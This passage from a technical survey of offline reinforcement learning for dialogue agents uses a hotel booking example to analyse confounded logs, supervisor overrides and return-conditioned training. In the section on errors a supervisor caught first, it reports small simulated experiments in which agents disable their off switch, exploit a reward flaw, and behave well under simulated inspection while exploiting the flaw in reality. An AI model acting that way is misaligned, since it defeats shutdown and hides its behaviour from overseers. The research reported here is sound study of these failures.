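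Splicing the learner's message into the recording can be worse. "You're booked for Friday 12 June" then comes directly before "The 19th", so the guest's answer to the old assistant's question looks like an immediate correction. Because every guest who answered that question gave a date, every wrong guess appears to be corrected, and the correction rate in the learner's data is 1.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty for learning from demonstrations in general. Once the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer matches the learner's situation. Switching to another recording in which the agent did take the learner's action doesn't fully solve the problem, because that agent may have acted for a reason the recording omits. The difficulty would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence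 of actions and replies. The paper leaves it as an open problem.

Research on dialogue usually discusses a related problem, covariate shift, in which an agent's own messages lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning*, explain that the chance of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of turns. Besides imitating the human agent, their method learns from how one recorded turn leads to the next. On a dataset of film recommendations, it scored 0.71 at predicting the human agent's next move, against 0.63 for plain imitation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test used recorded histories, so it did not show how the agent would handle the results of its own errors.

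Logged histories make users look more helpful only if the old agent was more careful than the learner. If the old agent was careless, the logs will include irritated users whom the learner would not have irritated, and the learner may become too cautious. To find out which applies, a developer can collect the turns where the learner proposes GUESS but the old agent asked a question, then read the user's next message. If those messages answer a question the learner did not ask, the program should stop using the recording at that point. To learn what follows a guess, it should use conversations in which an agent guessed, though these may also be biased, depending on why the agent guessed.

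### Operators who knew more than the log shows

Imagine that a quarter of the hotel's guests are attentive and correct 90 per cent of wrong dates, while the rest correct 10 per cent. A receptionist who answers the chats can see each guest's past bookings on a screen and has learned to recognise the attentive guests. The receptionist guesses dates only for them and asks everyone else, so guests in the log correct 90 per cent of wrong guesses. An agent that cannot see the screen will guess for everyone, and guests will correct only 30 per cent of its wrong guesses (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3).

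Statisticians call it confounding when something hidden influences both an action and its result. In this example, the log is complete, the guests are real, and the wording does not have to change.

Ortega and colleagues explain the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box. Someone watching the expert open box 1 can use Bayes' rule to infer that the prize is there:

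P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

A model trained on the expert's record therefore predicts that opening box 1 always leads to the prize. This is correct for the expert. But if an agent that does not know where the prize is opens box 1, its choice says nothing about the prize's location. The calculation has to leave out the evidence that the expert's choice would have supplied. Writing do(open 1) for a choice made in this way:

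P(prize | do(open 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The same distinction separates the two correction rates at the hotel:

P(correction | receptionist guesses wrongly) = 0.9

P(correction | do(guess), wrong date) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The mistake can also happen within a conversation. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a recorded sequence. In the hotel's records, the receptionist who wrote "You're booked for Friday 12 June" may usually have known the guest meant the 12th. If the model guesses the date and writes the same sentence, it may then treat its own words as evidence that the guest meant the 12th. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

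They illustrate it with five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent imitating this expert picks machine 3 and loses. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But an agent that mistakes its own pick for the expert's also multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the agent becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

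In two of the three 20-round runs the paper shows, an agent that counted its own picks as evidence settled on a wrong machine. In three more runs where the agent did not count them, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end. This is a small demonstration, but it suggests how a dialogue agent might discount a user's objection, like the imagined chatbot at the start of the paper that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said that the menu is tacos. The effect should be small when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and larger when it leaves them ambiguous, as with "Friday". An agent that later trains on its own conversations can learn what its guesses lead to.

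Operators' hidden knowledge can leave traces in the log. If receptionists guess the date correctly 95 per cent of the time and nothing in the transcripts indicates it, they are using other information. If chats reach receptionists more or less at random, a lower correction rate among those who guess more often is a sign that receptionists choose whom to guess with. In the example above, a receptionist who guesses with only the most attentive tenth of guests would see a correction rate of 0.9, while one who guesses with 80 per cent of guests, including all the attentive ones, would see 0.35.

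The simplest remedy is to record what the operator saw. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, give the example of a door that opens with button A when a light is red and with button B when it is green. A colour-blind observer who watches someone else press the buttons cannot tell how often either would work if pressed without regard to the light's colour. If the record includes the colour, the observer can work out how often each button opens the door under each colour, then average those rates, weighted by how often each colour occurs. If the light is red 60 per cent of the time, button A would open the door 60 per cent of the time.

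The hotel could do the same with attentive and inattentive guests, but only if receptionists sometimes guess with both. Gasse and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody recorded the hidden information. It combines the log with a smaller set of interactions in which the learner chose its own actions, and fits a single model with a hidden variable to both. They proved the method correct and tested it on toy problems, not on dialogue. The hotel could collect the smaller set by choosing randomly between GUESS and ASK for a few hundred ambiguous requests.

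### Errors that a supervisor caught first

Some services have a person check the agent's messages before users see them. Suppose the hotel's assistant proposes 1,000 guesses, 500 of them wrong. A supervisor who can see the guests' records replaces 400 of the wrong guesses with questions, and each of these conversations has a return of 0.8. The other 100 wrong guesses reach guests, who correct 30 and miss 70.

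If the log records the action that the assistant proposed, all 1,000 conversations count as guesses:

GUESS = (500 × 1 + 400 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.841

This makes guessing look better than asking. The agent has mistaken the supervisor's help for the guests' behaviour, so the figure is accurate only while the supervisor is there. If the hotel withdraws the supervisor, GUESS will be worth only 0.605.

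If the log records the action that went ahead, the 400 replaced messages count as questions:

GUESS = (500 × 1 + 30 × 0.7) / 600 = 0.868

This is even further from 0.605, because the supervisor removed most of the bad guesses and left all the good ones.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) study the general problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds to the usual model a rule that gives the probability that each action is taken, given the state and the agent's policy. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the action the agent chooses is always taken.

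"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" proves that learning methods differ in how they respond to overrides. Q-learning updates the value of the executed action and assumes that the best available action will follow, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Sarsa instead uses the next action under the current policy. The "virtual" version uses the action the policy would have chosen, so it also ignores overrides. The "empirical" version uses the action that was executed, so it takes account of future overrides but not the present one. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they take account of all overrides.

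The experiments used small simulated worlds in which the agents learned by trial and error. In one, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward added 1 in either place. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3. In a second world, the agent could disable its off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later moves random.

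| Method | Supervised task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well when simulated, then exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

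The first two methods ignored interventions, so they did not tamper with the off switch, but they also disregarded the effect of the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the action were recorded before its modification, the modification would count as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. For the same reason, an agent trained on proposed messages learns to rely on the supervisor.

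In their model, the state contains everything that affects the outcome, so Q-learning can ignore the supervisor if the log records the executed actions. The hotel's supervisor acted on records that the assistant could not see, so the executed actions are confounded in the same way as the receptionist's.

The developer can fix this by storing both the message the agent proposed and the one that went out. The developer can then see that 500 of the 1,000 proposals were right and that guests corrected 30 of the 100 wrong dates they received. With those figures, GUESS is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.605. This assumes that guests would have corrected the errors the supervisor caught at the same rate as those the supervisor missed. If a log has only one field for the agent's message, the developer should find out which version it holds and whether anyone was editing messages at the time.

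### How often people correct errors

Developers can check their own estimates against published correction rates, but few studies count the errors that users left uncorrected. RoomLine's figures include these errors because annotators had transcribed what the callers said. The figure of 38 per cent for the football viewers also includes them, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

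Other figures can be mistaken for correction rates. Litman and colleagues found 672 corrections in 2,328 user turns, or 29 per cent, but most of the user turns did not follow an uncorrected error. Dividing corrections by misrecognised turns is also misleading, because it counts repeated attempts. This ratio is 0.46 for the version of the train system that confirmed details explicitly, 0.72 for one that mentioned them in passing, and 0.76 for one that did not confirm them at all, which makes people seem to correct most when the system showed them least. In the version without confirmation, the system misrecognised 4.8 of the 7.1 corrections in an average task, and each failure could prompt another attempt.

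*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer. In a sample from LMSYS, a service where people compare models, 43 of 74 did. Every WildChat conversation in the sample had a second message, so people who gave up after one answer were absent. Praise was rare, so silence after a guess is little evidence that the guess was right or wrong.

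Automatic counting introduces the opposite error. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, so a developer who used it to count corrections would underestimate the correction rate. The newer models that Potts and Sudhof used agreed on 94 per cent of their failure labels, although models can agree on a wrong label.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used planted errors, but a language model wrote the users' objections too, so the experiment cannot measure how often real people would object. The results do suggest that the content of an objection matters. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 90.9 per cent of its answers when the user indicated what was wrong, 84.9 per cent when the user said only that the answer was wrong, and 81.7 per cent when the user gave no feedback.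 A bare "That's wrong" may therefore be worth less than the 0.7 that the hotel example assigns to a corrected booking.

None of these three chatbot studies measures what share of known errors real users leave uncorrected. The nearest figure is Potts and Sudhof's finding that users gave no overt sign of a problem in half of the failed conversations with more than one user message. That figure counts conversations instead of errors, and it depends on a model having correctly classified which conversations failed. The rate also varies with the task. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see that it is broken, whereas a hotel guest has no comparable test until the night of the stay.

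## Training on the conversations that went well

An agent can learn to rely on guests' corrections even from a log with none of the problems above. Suppose the hotel has a complete log of 4,000 ambiguous requests. The old assistant chose between ASK and GUESS at random, and its guests behaved exactly as future guests will, correcting 30 per cent of wrong dates:

| Logged conversations | Return | Number |
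|---|---|---|
| ASK | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| GUESS, right date | 1 | 1,000 |
| GUESS, wrong date, guest corrects it | 0.7 | 300 |
| GUESS, wrong date, nobody notices | 0 | 700 |

The old assistant's average return was 0.7025, halfway between 0.8 for asking and 0.605 for guessing. A policy that guesses with probability g averages 0.8 − 0.195g. Training therefore raises the average return if it brings g below one half, and lowers it if g ends up above one half.

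The simplest methods of offline reinforcement learning fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, to reproduce the recorded agent's messages. They work like plain imitation, but weight each conversation according to its return, and they don't estimate values. Much of their appeal is that ordinary fine-tuning software can run them with few changes.

### Copying only the best conversations

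In filtered fine-tuning, the developer sorts the conversations by return, keeps those above a threshold, and trains the model to predict the agent's messages in them. Training maximises

Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every agent message a in the remaining conversations, and s is the conversation before that message.

Suppose the hotel keeps the top quarter of conversations. Only the 1,000 lucky guesses have a return of 1, so they make up the whole training set. The model trained on them always guesses and earns 0.605, which is less than the 0.7025 of the assistant it learned from. Every conversation in the training set is genuine, but the filter has removed the other 1,000 guesses, so the training set contains no evidence that guessing can go wrong.

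The filter ranks actions by their chance of reaching the threshold, not by their average return, so it favours guesses, which reach 1 half the time, over questions, which never do. The new model improves on one narrow measure, since the share of conversations with a perfect return rises from 25 to 50 per cent. The harm falls on the other half of conversations, which the filter ignores.

A looser threshold works better here. If the hotel keeps the top three quarters, the training set contains 1,000 lucky guesses and all 2,000 questions. The model then guesses a third of the time and gets a return of 0.735. If the hotel instead recorded only whether the guest ended up with the right room, it would keep 1,300 guesses and 2,000 questions, for a return of 0.723. But a developer who doesn't already know which action is better has no obvious way to choose the threshold.

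Copying only the successes can produce a policy far from the best one, even when success is a yes-or-no measure. *Dichotomy of Control* gives an example with two slot machines. The better machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, but the recorded player used it for only 10 per cent of plays. The other machine pays out 10 per cent of the time and got the remaining plays. Wins on each machine therefore make up 9 per cent of all plays (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a model that copies the winning plays picks each machine half the time and wins 50 per cent of its plays. That is more than the recorded player's 18 per cent, but always using the better machine would win 90 per cent. In experiments with 1,000 recorded plays, both filtered imitation and return conditioning behaved this way.

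### Asking the model for a high return

Return conditioning uses the whole log. The training program attaches to each agent message the return R that followed it, and trains the model to predict the message from the conversation and the return together:

maximise Σ log π(a | s, R)

When the model is in use, the developer sets R to a high value, and the model produces the kind of message that preceded high returns in the log. The best-known version of this method is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model.

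This method has seen the failures, so it might seem safer than a filter. On the hotel's log it behaves as follows:

| Return requested | Matching conversations | What the model does | Actual average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 guesses | Always guesses | 0.605 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 questions | Always asks | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 300 guesses | Always guesses | 0.605 |
| 0 | 700 guesses | Always guesses | 0.605 |

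Requesting a perfect conversation produces the same behaviour as requesting a disastrous one. Requesting a return of 0.8 gives the best policy, but the developer would have to know already that 0.8 is the highest return the agent can reliably achieve, and training was supposed to discover that. The right target also depends on the guest's message. If a guest writes "Friday 12 June", the agent has nothing to guess and can safely aim for 1.

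Villaflor and colleagues had this problem in a toy driving task. A car follows another that brakes hard in half the trials and speeds up in the rest, and the follower can't tell in advance which will happen. The follower earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 for a crash. A Decision Transformer given the highest recorded return as its target crashed every time the leading car braked, and its return averaged 28.5. When the target was the average return of the best recorded controller, it never crashed but drove too cautiously on a clear road, and its return was 68.9. Tuning the target by hand raised this to 73.4, still below the best recorded controller's 78.6. The team considered the tuned value arbitrary and expected a good one to be very hard to find in more complex settings.

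The gambling task of Paster and colleagues shows that the mistake need not be all-or-nothing. One action always pays 1, and two gambles lose money on average. In data from a player who chose at random, a third of the plays that paid exactly 1 came from a gamble with an average return of −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

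⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

### Weighting every conversation by its return

Reward-weighted fine-tuning also keeps the whole log, but lets some conversations count for more than others:

maximise Σ w × log π(a | s)

Here w is a weight that depends on the return of the conversation. If the model can fit the data exactly, its probability of choosing an action is proportional to the total weight of the conversations in which the old agent chose it. The result depends heavily on the formula for w:

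| Weight of each conversation | Total for GUESS | Total for ASK | Share of guesses | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its return | 1,210 | 1,600 | 43% | 0.716 |
| exp(its return / 0.1) | 22.4 million | 6.0 million | 79% | 0.646 |
| exp(average return of its action / 0.1) | 0.85 million | 6.0 million | 12% | 0.776 |

Weighting by the return improves on the old assistant because the total for each action is the number of times it occurred multiplied by its average return, and that average includes lucky and unlucky guesses in their true proportions. The exponential formula counts each lucky guess 7.4 times as much as a question, instead of 1.25 times, while an unnoticed error at worst adds almost nothing. The total then depends on the average of the exponentials, which is the risk-seeking calculation described earlier, and it produces the same 79 per cent.

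The third row averages each action's returns before taking the exponential, as in Levine's remedy, and gives the same 12 per cent. But averaging first requires estimating each action's value, which these simple methods were meant to avoid.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain why the linear formula works in general. When the weights are proportional to the return, the new policy is

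new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

where Q is the value under the old policy. They prove that a policy of this form never earns less than the old one, if the model learns it exactly. The gain from one round is modest. On the hotel's log, each round multiplies the odds of guessing by 0.605 / 0.8, or 0.756, so if the hotel collected new conversations with each new policy, the share of guesses would fall from 50 to 20 per cent after five rounds.

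The failure in the paper's title has a different cause. When one model learns to pursue several goals, the training program pools everything the agent did under all of them, then reweights the pooled behaviour for each goal. An agent with a single goal avoids this step. In a simple example with two goals, pooling lowered returns by 13 per cent. A hotel could have this problem if it told receptionists to save time on some days and to avoid wrong bookings on others, then trained one model on the conversations from both. The remedy is to learn the pooled policy separately and divide its effect out. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3 per cent, but it was 149 per cent when the recorded actions were lopsided and 62 per cent when the goals were.

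The export in the previous section left out most of the unnoticed errors, which made guessing look better than asking. Linear weighting avoids this problem because those conversations have a return of 0, so their weight is 0 whether or not they are in the data. If no conversations with questions are missing, the totals remain 1,210 for guessing and 1,600 for asking, and the model still guesses 43 per cent of the time. Linear weighting doesn't protect against errors that the log records as successes. If the hotel gave all 700 unnoticed errors a return of 1, the model would guess 54 per cent of the time.

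Shifting the zero point by adding 1 to every return would not change which policy is best, but it would raise the share of guesses from 43 to 47 per cent and remove the protection against missing failures.

### Taking luck out of the label

Conditioning on a return goes wrong because the return contains information about chance events. Paster and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let z be any label that a program can attach to a recorded conversation, such as its return. With unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model, a policy that conditions on z achieves z every time if and only if

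P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

at every step. For a dialogue agent, this means that anyone who has read the conversation up to and including the agent's latest message learns nothing more about the user's reply from z. A return of 1 fails the test. Half of all guests who receive a guess meant the date the assistant booked, but among conversations with a return of 1, all of them did. The label "the agent guessed" passes, because it describes only the agent's part.

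*Dichotomy of Control* gives a counterexample to the first version of this theorem, which used only the latest state and action. The corrected version requires the whole history, which a dialogue agent normally has.

ESPER, the method that Paster and colleagues built on the theorem, has three stages. First, a neural network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. A second network learns to predict each next state with the help of the cluster label, while the first learns to make the label useless for that prediction. Putting every trajectory in one cluster would meet this requirement, so the label must also help predict the agent's actions. Next, ESPER replaces each trajectory's return with an estimate of its cluster's average return. Finally, it trains a return-conditioned policy on these averages.

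If this worked perfectly on the hotel's log, every guess would be labeled 0.605 and every question 0.8, so the best action would have the highest label.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that estimates values. Besides the gambling task, they used two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data came from a player who always dropped pieces there and hoped for such a lapse. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, chance decides where new tiles appear. The best possible score was 1 in each task:

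| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives the Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four as 0.80 in its table but at most 0.2 in its text. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, which makes the lower figure more plausible. In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to five million steps, did not help the return-conditioned agent.

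*Dichotomy of Control* has the same aim but uses a learned summary of the future instead of clusters. Training requires this summary to have no mutual information with the next reward or the next state, given the history and the agent's action. The summary can therefore describe the agent's later actions but not chance outcomes. When the agent is run, the program samples many summaries, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. This method recovered the best policy at every setting tested in the slot-machine task. In FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent often slips sideways, all the methods performed similarly on good data. When 70 per cent of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while the new method still performed reasonably well.

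The paper also criticises ESPER for ignoring chance in the rewards themselves and for merging different behaviours whose average returns are equal. It proves that its own method's estimated return equals the return the policy earns, assuming perfect learning and an environment that behaves in use as it did in the data. The guarantee therefore does not cover a log from unusually attentive guests.

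Villaflor and colleagues separate the driver's choices from chance by training two models. One generates plans the driver might follow, and the other generates ways the surrounding traffic might behave. Each model has at most 16 settings, so a computer can try every combination, of which there are at most 256. The planner picks the plan whose worst predicted return is highest. In the toy driving task it never crashed, and its return of 78.5 almost matched that of the best recorded controller.

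Its lead was smaller in NoCrash, a more realistic driving simulation, where it completed 96.3 per cent of routes, compared with 95.3 per cent for plain imitation and 92.0 per cent for a Decision Transformer aiming at the highest recorded return. A value-based method beat all three, completing 99.0 per cent.

Planning for the worst case would make the hotel's agent too cautious. The worst result of a guess is a return of 0, so the agent would always ask. Asking is right when the correction rate is 0.3, but the agent would still ask if guests corrected 95 per cent of wrong dates, when guessing would have an expected return of 0.83. A planner that averaged over guests' likely replies could choose to ask in the first case and guess in the second.

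None of these four papers tested a dialogue agent. Their arguments about probability still apply to dialogue, because a user's reply is a chance event from the agent's point of view. Their fixes are harder to transfer. ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of what happens next, and Paster and colleagues warn that its clustering may fail without one. In a conversation, that model would have to predict what the user will write.

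### The evidence from dialogue

An early comparison on dialogue data came out well for the simple methods. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, used three collections of task-oriented conversations: MultiWoz, which covers hotels, trains and restaurants among other domains; ABCD, from retail customer service; and TaskMaster-3, about cinema tickets. They first trained a small language model by plain imitation and had it generate replies. A reply earned a reward of 1 if an automatic measure judged it close enough in meaning to what the human agent had written, and 0 otherwise. The team then trained further models on the generated replies:

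| Average reward | Plain imitation | Filtered fine-tuning | Return conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.276 | 0.307 | 0.321 |
| MultiWoz | 0.130 | 0.179 | 0.171 |
| TaskMaster-3 | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.460 |

Human judges agreed with the ranking. On 100 examples, they rated similarity to the human reply at 1.98 out of 3 for plain imitation, 2.27 for filtering and 2.36 for return conditioning. Return conditioning had a clearer advantage when training data were scarce, perhaps because filtering discards examples.

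These results don't show whether the methods lead an agent to trust users too much. Each episode ended with the agent's reply, before any user could respond. The reward depended only on the agent's words, so a user's help could never raise it. Sodhi and colleagues left rewards that extend over several turns to future work. The models in this comparison had 82 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

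Later work extended reward weighting to several turns. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, the team behind *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* presented a method for agents that reason about an answer or ask clarifying questions. An earlier version by Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derives the linear weights from the goal of maximising the expected return. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Taking u as the probability of a conversation under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one gives, for rewards that are never negative:

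expected return of the new policy ≥ average over the log of [ r × log π(conversation) ] + constant

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the agent's messages and the user's replies. Its logarithm is a sum, and the user's terms don't depend on the policy. Dropping those terms leaves fine-tuning on the agent's messages, weighted by the return r. The bound is exact only when the new policy equals the old one, so it justifies a small change to the policy better than a large one.

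Mukherjee and colleagues call this version ReFit. Their second version, SWiFt, standardises the rewards across several conversations about the same task by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Conversations with below-average rewards then have negative weights, which makes the model less likely to repeat the messages in them, but the lower bound no longer applies.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and six sets of questions, with 500 tasks in each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded each conversation, and its overall grade served as the reward. The table gives the share of correct final answers when the model had to write out its reasoning. STaR-GATE is a form of filtered fine-tuning:

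| Questions | Untrained | STaR-GATE | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| SciQA (science) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| MathDial (mathematics tutoring) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Weighting did about as well as filtering or better throughout, but its advantage depended on the set-up. When the model did not have to write out its reasoning, SWiFt and STaR-GATE differed on ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA by no more than the standard error. Some grades are also puzzling. On CoSQL, with written reasoning, the untrained model received an average grade of 5.65 out of 10 and SWiFt received 4.87, although training was meant to raise the grade.

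The user in these experiments followed a fixed script. It posed the problem, encouraged the agent to think harder, and then asked for a final answer, whatever the agent had written. The experiments therefore don't test whether users notice the agent's errors. The study is good evidence that weighting by reward can beat filtering over three turns, but it doesn't show how well either method works with users whose behavior varies.

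The difference between the two versions could matter once users vary. Mukherjee and colleagues standardised returns over three conversations per task. Suppose the hotel does the same, and in one group the agent asked in two conversations and guessed in the third. If the guess was right, the returns are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and the guess gets a standardised weight of +1.15. If the guess was wrong, its weight is −1.15 whether the guest corrected it or nobody noticed, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a small loss and a ruined booking.

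Across all possible groups of three drawn from an even mix of questions and guesses, the weights for and against guessing nearly cancel. If guesses were right 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, the weights would favour guessing, even though a guess would be worth only 0.64. Larger groups reduce this distortion because their means and standard deviations vary less from group to group. But even with large groups, SWiFt lacks ReFit's protection when failures are missing from the data. In the hotel's filtered export, guesses average 0.908 and all conversations average 0.843, so the standardised weights would favour guessing.

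### Where the simple methods are sound

If the same message in the same situation always led to the same return, a high return could not be due to luck. Copying the best conversations would then mean copying the best choices, and ESPER would have nothing to correct. Paster and colleagues note that each trajectory then forms its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. The two methods performed similarly on simulated robot tasks without randomness.

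Simple methods can be more dependable than those that estimate values when the whole reward arrives at the end of an episode, as it often does in dialogue. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared a Decision Transformer, CQL and plain imitation on simulated robots. When rewards arrived throughout each episode, CQL scored 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. When the whole reward arrived at the end, CQL fell to 40.8 while the Decision Transformer hardly changed, at 76.6. This is probably because CQL has to pass the final reward back one step at a time, whereas the Decision Transformer's return conditioning attaches it directly to every action.

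Bhargava and colleagues also tested the trained agents with random disturbances to their actions. With good data and moderate disturbances, performance dropped by about the same amount for all three methods. With worse data and stronger disturbances, CQL held up best. But the team added the disturbances only after training, so the recorded data contained no successes that were due to them. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a method mistakes lucky successes for skill, because it measured only how well a trained policy withstands disturbances.

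Some dialogue tasks come close to the favourable case. If the user only supplies facts the agent requests, and a program can check the final answer, most of the variation in returns comes from the agent's own messages. But when the agent is selling, negotiating or guessing what an ambiguous date means, the same message can succeed with one user and fail with the next.

To find out which case applies, a developer can group the points in the log where the agent took the same action in a similar situation, then check how much the returns vary within each group. If they hardly vary, a filter is safe. If they vary a lot, the developer can replace each return with its group's average before filtering, which does by hand what ESPER tries to learn. On the hotel's log, the top half would then be the 2,000 questions, and the model trained on them would earn 0.8. The groups have to be broad enough for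 luck to average out, but narrow enough to keep "for Friday" and "for Friday 12 June" separate.

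## Training with value estimates and pessimism

Replacing each return with its group's average is a simple form of value estimation, and it works when a developer can sort the log into a few kinds of situation. Value-based methods train a neural network to estimate such averages. On the hotel's complete log of 4,000 requests, GUESS averages 0.605 and ASK averages 0.8, so an agent whose network has learned both averages will choose ASK.

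A real agent can write any sentence, though, and the network is likely to overrate some that aren't in the log. Most value-based methods for dialogue therefore add some form of pessimism about unfamiliar messages. They also need to keep a user's lucky reply from inflating the value of the message before it, which pessimism doesn't do.

### Staying close to a language model

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots for casual conversation on a log of chats with real users. They had put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's response. Some rewards depended on the chatbot's text, such as whether it asked a question, and others depended on the user's reaction, such as laughter or a positive tone.

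Ordinary Q-learning failed on this log. When rewarded for asking questions, the chatbot asked only questions, made every message as long as possible and drifted into nonsense such as "where did you say to me?"

The team's main remedy was KL-control, which Jaques and several colleagues had already applied to dialogue in 2019. It makes the agent pay for departing from p, a language model trained on ordinary text:

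maximise (expected return) / c − KL( π ‖ p )

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and p, and the temperature c sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective is

π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / c )

A word that is very improbable under p therefore stays improbable unless its estimated value is very high.

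A second remedy lowers uncertain estimates. Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network. The program calculates each future value M times, with a different random selection dᵢ switched off each time, and keeps the lowest result:

Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1, …, M of Q(s′, a′; dᵢ)

Where data are scarce, the M estimates tend to disagree, and the lowest lies well below their average.

For the test, 80 crowd workers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and rated them on five seven-point scales, which gives a maximum total of 35. The table also shows how positively the workers reacted during the chat, on a scale where 0 is average:

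| Chatbot | Total rating | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the dropout minimum | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| An earlier offline method (batch-constrained Q-learning) | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL-control, Q-learning version | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, Ψ-learning version | 11.30 | 0.25 |

KL-control did better than the other reinforcement learning methods, while the dropout minimum added little. But the workers preferred the chatbot trained without reinforcement learning. The chatbots trained with KL-control drew more laughter and warmth, which they were rewarded for, but also repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that with so little data, the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. Some of those conversations may have gone well because of the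 user.

Ψ-learning replaces the maximum over the agent's next words with a log-sum-exp. The same formula made the hotel's agent overrate GUESS when it covered guests' replies, but Ψ-learning applies it only to the agent's own words. If the network learns the average of its training targets, a lucky reply from a user gets no extra weight.

Neither remedy helps when the log misrepresents users. The model p was trained on film dialogue and Reddit, so staying close to it keeps the chatbot's sentences plausible but provides little information about how people respond to a chatbot. The team also removed 882 pairs from the log that contained profanity, one-character messages or invalid input, so that the chatbots would not learn abusive language. If some of those messages were complaints, the filter made users look slightly more satisfied than they were.

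### Scoring messages that a language model proposes

CHAI, the bargaining agent of Verma and colleagues, plays the seller and uses a language model to limit which messages it considers. The agent learned from logged conversations in which crowd workers played buyer and seller for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward for a sale is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, and a rejected offer carries a penalty of 20.

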